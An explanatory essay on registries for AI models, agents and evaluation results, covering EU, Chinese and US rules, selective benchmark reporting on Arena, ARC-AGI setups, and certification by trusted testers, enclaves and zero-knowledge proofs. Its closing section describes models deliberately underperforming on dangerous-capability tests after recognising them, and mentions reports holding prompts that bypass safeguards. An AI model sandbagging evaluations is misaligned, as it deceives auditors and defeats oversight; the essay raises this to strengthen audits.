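The AI Act (European Union, 2024) has two separate arrangements. One, set out in Articles 49 and 71, is a database of high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education or policing. The entries describe these products, not the models inside them. Under Annex VIII, an ordinary entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, and its market status. If an outside body has certified the system, the entry also includes a copy of the certificate. The database is closer to a register of certificates than to the form proposed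 in 2024.

*Article 49, EU AI Act* (2024) requires AI systems for critical infrastructure to be registered nationally. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. Entries in this section leave out the description of how the system works and the details of any certificate, both of which public entries include. Leaving them out is a sensible precaution against leaks as long as the authorities can get the missing information from the provider.

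In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened another kind of entry, for systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list but whose providers conclude that they pose no significant risk. Providers must still register these systems, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the entry or list the member states where the system is available. They must still write up their assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

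This change brings the database closer to a pointer registry, since the reasons now stay with the provider. A job applicant rejected by such a system can still find out which exemption the provider relied on, but no longer why the provider thought it applied.

The same regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as lifts or toys. The duty to register will presumably have little effect before then.

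A different rule covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", or as soon as the provider knows that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training ends. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission publishes a list of the models. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

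China requires some developers to file after release. McKernon and colleagues describe rules dating from 2021 for algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion. Within ten days of release, the provider must report its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. The authorities publish lists of filings, but not the full self-assessments. A draft Chinese standard of 2024, described by Hadfield, would in effect turn filing into licensing, because models would have to answer a set share of questions from a standard list "correctly".

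The United States has no national registry of AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order included a reporting duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The law therefore covers some models that are not on sale, but it does not create a searchable register of them.

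Three major AI proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could read sensitive documents without the government having to store copies.

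### Arguments against a registry

A database with details of every leading model would attract spies. McKernon and colleagues take this threat seriously, citing the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They would protect the registry against both hackers and burglars, and they chose not to request detailed information about hardware partly because of this risk. By the same reasoning, they should have left out security plans and detailed test results too, since nobody can steal documents from a registry that doesn't hold them.

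The burden on developers is a weaker objection, at least for now. Hadfield put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, and two updates a year cost little by comparison. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly updates, which the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024, because they would create constant pressure for little extra information. The expense could matter more if falling computing costs brought small companies above the thresholds.

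McKernon and colleagues say that their registry imposes no safety standards and is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list what a government could build on it later, including licences, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. The proposals have already moved towards such controls. In 2023, Hadfield and co-authors mentioned removal from the registry as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. By 2026, Hadfield was also proposing to suspend a model's registration if the model itself was dangerous. If customers may not use unregistered models, suspending a registration takes the product off the market.

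Such a power may well be justified, but it should have its own rules. A statute could specify what danger justifies a suspension, how long it lasts and how quickly a court must review it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which favours government approval before the release of frontier models, acknowledges that approval raises new questions under American law, including questions about the constitutional protection of free speech. A registry that had to accept every complete entry would probably raise fewer such questions.

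Registry entries can be short if the law gives officials the right to demand documents from the people listed. Other critics could reasonably complain that short entries would give regulators almost no information, and McKernon and colleagues describe the EU database as mainly a contact directory. A directory is quite useful to officials who can demand documents, but of little use to those who can't. Officials also need enough expertise to know what to ask for, which is one reason Hadfield wants the government to run the registry with its own technical staff.

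### What could open an entry

A model's retirement is the nearest equivalent to a testator's death, but it is a poor release condition because the company chooses the date. The weights also remain as dangerous as before, and the retired model's confidential details may also apply to its successor.

A serious incident would be a better condition for giving investigators access to the underlying documents. Blycha and colleagues cite the rules for aircraft cockpit recordings, which investigators may use after an accident. The rules forbid other uses unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to that investigation and future ones. After an AI incident, investigators could likewise get the developer's test reports and records for the model involved without making them public. Unlike a plane crash, an incident inside a laboratory may be known only to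 the developer. The law would therefore have to require developers to report incidents and let investigators also act on evidence from employees or victims.

A set publication date may be enough for less dangerous details. Figures for a model's size and computing use lose much of their commercial value as methods improve, so a registry could publish them three or four years after release. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards should stay secret for longer, since it may also work on newer models. The weights need no publication date, because inspectors can test the model on the developer's premises.

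If the developer goes bankrupt, the registry's main task is to find out who takes over the weights. Officials would need to tell the new custodian its duties but would have no reason to publish anything.

For most other disputes, a court order is probably the best condition, and technology can help enforce it. Blycha and colleagues describe contracts that let an AI agent act only after a set number of named parties have each supplied part of a credential. A similar lock on a confidential report could require one part from the regulator and another from a judge, so neither could open it alone.

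If developers register models before release, the public search page should also hide those models until they are released. A search for an unreleased model should return the same reply as a search for an unregistered name, so that competitors can't discover the model by guessing its name.

### Registries of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending emails, ordering goods or signing contracts. Hadfield uses a test suggested by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent gets $100,000 and must make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might have to hire people and deal with suppliers and warehouses. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

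Companies already register an address and someone who will accept legal papers. Hadfield proposes a similar public record for AI agents, linking each one to a person or company accountable for it. If the law eventually let agents own property and be sued themselves, the record would link them to their own assets instead. Anyone who dealt with an agent would have to check its registration, and the government could withdraw it if the agent broke the law. Private registries could serve their own members, but Hadfield thinks only a public one can deal with outsiders, such as someone an agent has harmed.

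A registry of agents therefore has to be more open than a registry of models. Officials can use confidential entries about models, but suppliers need to be able to read the entries about agents themselves.

Blycha and colleagues try to combine openness with secrecy in their November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each registered agent is tied to an identified person or company, but the public record does not show names. When two companies make a contract that governs their agents, the registry gets only a commitment to the text, and the contract stays with the companies and their systems. Software attached to each agent checks its actions against the contract and records each decision, with a hash of the message the agent sent or received. In their example of a payment between two banks, the payment details stay with the banks unless the contract provides for a recording.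 If the client cancels the instruction, the agent loses its authority to pay.

This applies the pointer registry idea very thoroughly, but it is still a design. Blycha and colleagues have not finished the technical specification for how an agent proves its authority, and they list registry governance and practical testing among their open questions. A public record without names also raises the problem of the release condition again. The unpaid supplier may have a contract that identifies the other side, but a stranger the agent has harmed has only the registry entry. Filing a claim in court would be a reasonable condition for releasing the name.

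Agents can also be short-lived. Blycha and colleagues mention one that exists for thirty seconds, and their software would keep a record of its actions after it had gone. Separate public entries for millions of such agents would be hard to search and mostly out of date. Registering the company that runs them and requiring it to keep the individual records would usually be more practical.

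## Registries of AI evaluation results

A registry entry for an AI model can record that someone holds a test report on it, but most people who ask about a model want the result. The result is often a single number, which a registry can publish while the owners keep the test and the model. However, a score means little without the details of the test, and developers often choose which scores to disclose.

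### What has to stay hidden

Unlike a will, a test question can lose its value once it has been disclosed. If it gets into the data for a model's next round of training, the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, lets anyone practise on a public set of tasks but tests commercial models on an unpublished set. Those models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the tasks there, and it requires developers to agree not to retain any of the data. It still calls the set "semi-private" because it accepts that some tasks may leak, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

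Developers won't give their weights to a tester. Even a model's answers can be worth protecting, because someone could use published answers to train a copycat model (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*).

Evaluation reports can contain dangerous information, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and the weapon instructions the model then produced. The developer needs both to fix the fault, but the same prompt might work on other companies' models for months. A registry entry can record only that testers found a serious way around the safeguards and who has the details.

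The material behind an AI evaluation is often split between a tester, who keeps the questions private, and a developer, who keeps the model weights private, whereas a notary holds the whole of a will. A certificate of the evaluation may therefore have to convince both parties, who don't trust each other, as well as the public.

### What an entry needs

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games whose rules and aims players have to work out for themselves. The scoring takes account of how many actions they need. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, but it scored 70.3 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's announcement of both results.

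| Field | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Test | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set |
| Setup | Provider adapter | Standard |
| Runs | One | One |
| Score | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Cost | $4,100 | $24,200 |
| Tester and certifier | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Date | November 2026 | November 2026 |

The 30-point gap comes from the difference in setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model with a similar gap, explains that the standard setup compares all models on the same terms, while the adapter shows how well a model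 does with its maker's own tools. Both results are worth knowing, but readers can't interpret a score unless they know which setup produced it.

A registry can also easily omit the setup used for an evaluation. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on 17 November 2026 but does not give the setup. The row covers both Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, whose best score was 98.2 per cent.

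The entry should also record how much reasoning the model was set to use. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard setup depending on this setting alone.

A model's name does not identify the exact version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test before its release, and that OpenAI later confirmed the released o3 was a different version. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on a popular leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human judges (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). A registry entry should therefore point to a registered set of weights and a registered product.

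A registry entry also needs the version of the test, because a model's scores can differ widely between versions. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash of October 2026 scored 94.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI, 78.1 per cent on the second and 5.81 per cent on the third. The date helps a reader judge how long the questions have been in use and may have been leaking.

The entry must also record who ran the test separately from who certified the result, since developers often test their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with two extra settings and claimed to have beaten Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize had scored at 30.16 per cent. Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup because the software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder.

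Finally, an entry needs to include the number of attempts. ARC Prize uses a single run, but one run of a published model may follow dozens of runs of unpublished models.

### Selective reporting

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. If one model scores *d* points more than another, it should win about

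1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests, not counting ties. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected some 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and worked out which companies the unnamed models belonged to. Meta had tested 27 private variants in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten in three months. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. A company could see the scores of all its variants and then publish only the best. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

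#### The best of 27

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of *μ*, and that the luck of the votes adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *n* measured scores will then, on average, be

*μ* + *m*ₙ*σ*

where *m*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below assumes that *σ* is 11 points, which roughly matches the margins of error in an experiment by the same researchers.

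| Variants tested | *m*ₙ | Average overstatement, in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A company that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score overstates it by about two standard deviations on average. The chance of a score being too high by two standard deviations or more is 2.3 per cent for a single test, but 46 per cent for at least one of 27 tests. The margin of error published beside the score doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if there had been only one test.

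A 22-point lead means winning 53 per cent of contests instead of half, which is not a large difference in quality. But leaderboards are so crowded that a small gap in scores can separate models by several places. When the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

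#### The leaderboard's reply

Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model lay within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that error. Arena also objected that no policy was secret, because it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and any provider could use them.

Arena's best argument was about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Using the formula above, 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for that many votes. The simulated gains imply that the variants' scores have a standard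 deviation of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Voting error can't produce that much spread, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in the variants' ability to win votes.

Arena is right that new votes reduce the error due to luck. If it pools 3,000 early votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of that error remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. If it counts only the new votes, none of it remains. But new votes don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that best suits Arena's voters, because that variant will keep winning.

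Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants privately and receive the results in confidence. If a company then releases one of those models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. A company can withdraw an unreleased model during a test, but it can't stop the test of a public one.

#### Registering tests in advance

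Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. A registry could achieve much of this without revealing a company's plans. Before each test, the tester would file an entry with the test's version, the setup and a cryptographic commitment to the model's identity. The registry would number the entries. When the company released a model, it would have to open the commitments for all the variants it had tested in preparation.

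With 27 entries on record, anyone could see that the published score was the best of 27 and allow for it. If the other 26 scores were public too, and the variants were equally good, their average would have a standard error of only about 2 points, so the extra tests would have made the measurement more accurate.

The tester should do the filing, because it knows how many tests it ran and usually gains less than the developer from hiding some of them. Arena already gives every private variant its own label, so filing would add little work.

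Advance registration has less effect on what a developer does privately. A developer can practise on ARC Prize's public tasks without limit, choose its best variant and register a single attempt at the hidden tasks. It can also run 20 different benchmarks and advertise only the eight with the best results. Mowshowitz remarks that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 were "as always somewhat selected". A registry would show the other 12 only if testers had registered them, and testers could not register benchmarks that a developer can download and run alone. Someone also has to check published results against the entries, since medical journals often published trials whose outcomes did not match the register.

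Under its rules, ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, so if the developer never releases the model, its score may never be published.

### Shared formats

Several projects now collect evaluation results in a common form. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduced a standard format in June, with software that converts existing results into it and a public collection that anyone can contribute to. The format records each score with the context needed to interpret it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), from the same month, builds on such collections with an interactive display for readers with different needs.

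Officials also need a way to record evaluation results from the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a database that holds the results of both automated tests and manual checks, so a fairness score and a completed checklist can appear in the same report. Its designers consider a shared format necessary for combining findings from different countries.

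These projects deal quite well with discrepancies like the one between 100 and 70.3 per cent, because a form with a field for the setup makes it obvious when someone has left it blank. They help less with cases like Meta's 27 variants, because a collection contains only the results people chose to contribute. Tidier records of the winning scores could even make the collection look more complete than it is. Adding an entry before each test would require little new software, but testers would have to agree to do it.

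### Certifying a result without showing the test or the model

#### A trusted tester

The simplest way to certify a result is for an independent party to run the test and vouch for the result. ARC Prize writes a configuration file that fixes the model's name, reasoning level and limits. It then sends the hidden tasks to the developer's servers and scores the answers. Its testing software is public, and it also publishes recordings of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers may display a badge beside a verified score.

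This method works for a model of any size, since the developer supplies the computers. It is also fairly cheap. The 12 published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. (ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, so either the policy or the practice needs correcting.)

Everyone has to trust the ARC Prize foundation. AI laboratories are among its donors, but it names them publicly, and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company. An academic panel reviews the foundation's methods but not each result. The foundation also has to trust the developer to delete the tasks and to test the same model that it sells. Anyone can copy a badge, because it is only a picture. A digital signature over all the fields in the entry would be harder to misuse, because it would no longer match the entry if someone dropped the words "provider adapter".

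#### Protected hardware

Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used these features to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

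The auditor agrees on the test with a regulator. An enclave then starts from published software and creates an encryption key, and the chip signs an attestation covering the software and the key. Once the developer and the auditor have checked the attestation, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also publishes an attestation in a transparency log, tying the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Later, a customer can use the model through another enclave, which will not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

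The prototype tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, and it took about 110 times as long. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from not being able to use a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the 48-fold cost to about fivefold. In 2025 such an enclave could not span several chips, so it could not run the largest models.

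Compressing a model changes what its certificate describes. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the full-precision version on the graphics chip. An attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike.

This method removes the need to trust the auditor to keep the weights secret, but everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the same audit on two makers' chips would make a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since breaking either chip would be enough to steal the model.

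#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. South and colleagues applied this to whole evaluations in 2024. The developer first converts the model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of its calculation is right. The developer then runs the test as usual and produces a proof that each answer came from weights with a particular hash. A further proof can combine these, so the public sees only the final score and the hash. Anyone can check the result in seconds without special hardware.

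Proving a single output token took 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000 parameters, which was tiny even then, and the key needed to produce the proof filled 219 gigabytes. Proving the results of a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken one machine 32 days.

Proving has since become much faster, as the figures in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Sable* (2026) show. *Sable* describes a new system and compares it with another, FlashProve.

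| System | Largest model in these sources | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one output token | Yes |
| zkLLM, as measured in 2026 | Llama 2, 7 billion (13 billion in *Sable*) | 388 seconds for one run of the 7-billion model | Yes |
| *Sable*, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Roughly 16 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | No |
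| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Roughly 10 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Yes |

The last two times follow from the published rates, which are about half a trillionth of a second or slightly more per parameter per token. FlashProve benefits from Llama 4 Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Hardware and software still greatly affect the time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, on ordinary processors.

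Quicker methods exist if some leakage is acceptable. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one in which the developer commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for checking. The proof includes the weights used in that part, so each proof reveals a little of the model.

A customer may also want to know whether the model running on a company's servers is the one that passed the test. South and colleagues suggest that the company answer at once and prove the answer later if challenged. If the company used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its answers, 60 random challenges would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide proofs for commercial services directly. The developer first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, and each proof refers back to it. The prepared weights take up about 32 bytes per parameter,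 or around 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

These proofs depend on sound cryptography, correct software and, in some systems, an honest initial setup, but they don't require a trusted tester or special chip. They cover only computations that someone has expressed as equations. Proving a count of correct multiple-choice answers is easy, but if the test asks the model to write a program, the prover must also prove that the program ran and gave the right output, which South and colleagues describe as much harder. The proofs also cannot show that the developer kept the questions out of the training data or that the result came from the developer's first attempt.

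For most registries, a trusted tester's signed certificate is still the sensible choice. Protected hardware and proofs are worth using when the two sides cannot agree on a tester, such as when one country inspects another's model.

### What developers have to file

The law now makes large developers report evaluations, but mostly to officials and seldom in a form that the public can search.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and keep a detailed description of the methods and results, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. The Commission also publishes a list of these models, so the arrangement is close to a pointer registry. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, must also give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market,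 with a short extension in some cases. The report must contain their evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help officials judge for themselves whether a test was any good, although the company draws them. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

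California's 2025 act, SB 53, makes more information public. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also submit summaries about internal use, normally every three months, which the public has no right to request. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

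Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After later amendments, the act resembles California's law, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027.

None of these laws requires developers to register a test before running it. If an official reads that a model passed a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, they can't tell whether the developer ran the test once or changed the prompts several times until the score looked safe. If developers had to number each attempt, the official could see how many there were, and developers would have little extra work.

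### Accurate scores that mislead

A certified score, like the certificate for an international will, shows only that the correct procedure was followed. Even if ARC Prize is right that GPT-6.2 Astra solved its games, people might still draw the wrong conclusion about what else the model can do.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of an era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize did not make that claim, and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent two months later, the software company Every tested the model on its own work. According to Mowshowitz, nobody on its team of 30 who tried the model switched to it.

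A developer can also improve a score without improving much else. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to Arena itself. The general point still holds, because both ArenaHard scores could have been certified as accurate.

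The danger is greater in safety tests, where the developer may want a low score and the model may be able to produce one. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by models as one of the problems audits face. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could do badly on purpose, or refuse a harmful request it would have carried out for a real customer. Even a perfect proof would then certify only that the model gave those answers.

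Strong secrecy can make it harder to notice that a model has recognised a test. The clearest signs are usually in the full record of what the model wrote and did, and an enclave that releases only one overall result hides that record from the auditor as well. The auditor could have the test program look for such signs and report how often they occur, but the program will find only what somebody thought to look for. The EU's random samples and ARC Prize's recordings are better in this respect.

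Scores depend on the test setup, so for a dangerous ability, the entry should give the highest score that testers could get with a serious effort, and describe that effort. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 had measured skill at breaking into computers. An official who saw only the standard result would have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra failed three tasks in ten, when anyone with OpenAI's own tools could have gotten it to complete them all. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies.

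Scores should still be certified, because a false score misleads people about both the model and the test. But an entry should also have room for evidence about the test, such as whether the tester read a sample of the full record, looked for signs that the model recognised the test, or hid the same tasks among ordinary work. If somebody later shows that models can recognise the test, the registry should attach a warning to every entry that relies on it and leave the original scores in place. Customers and officials who relied on a score would then know they need a new one.
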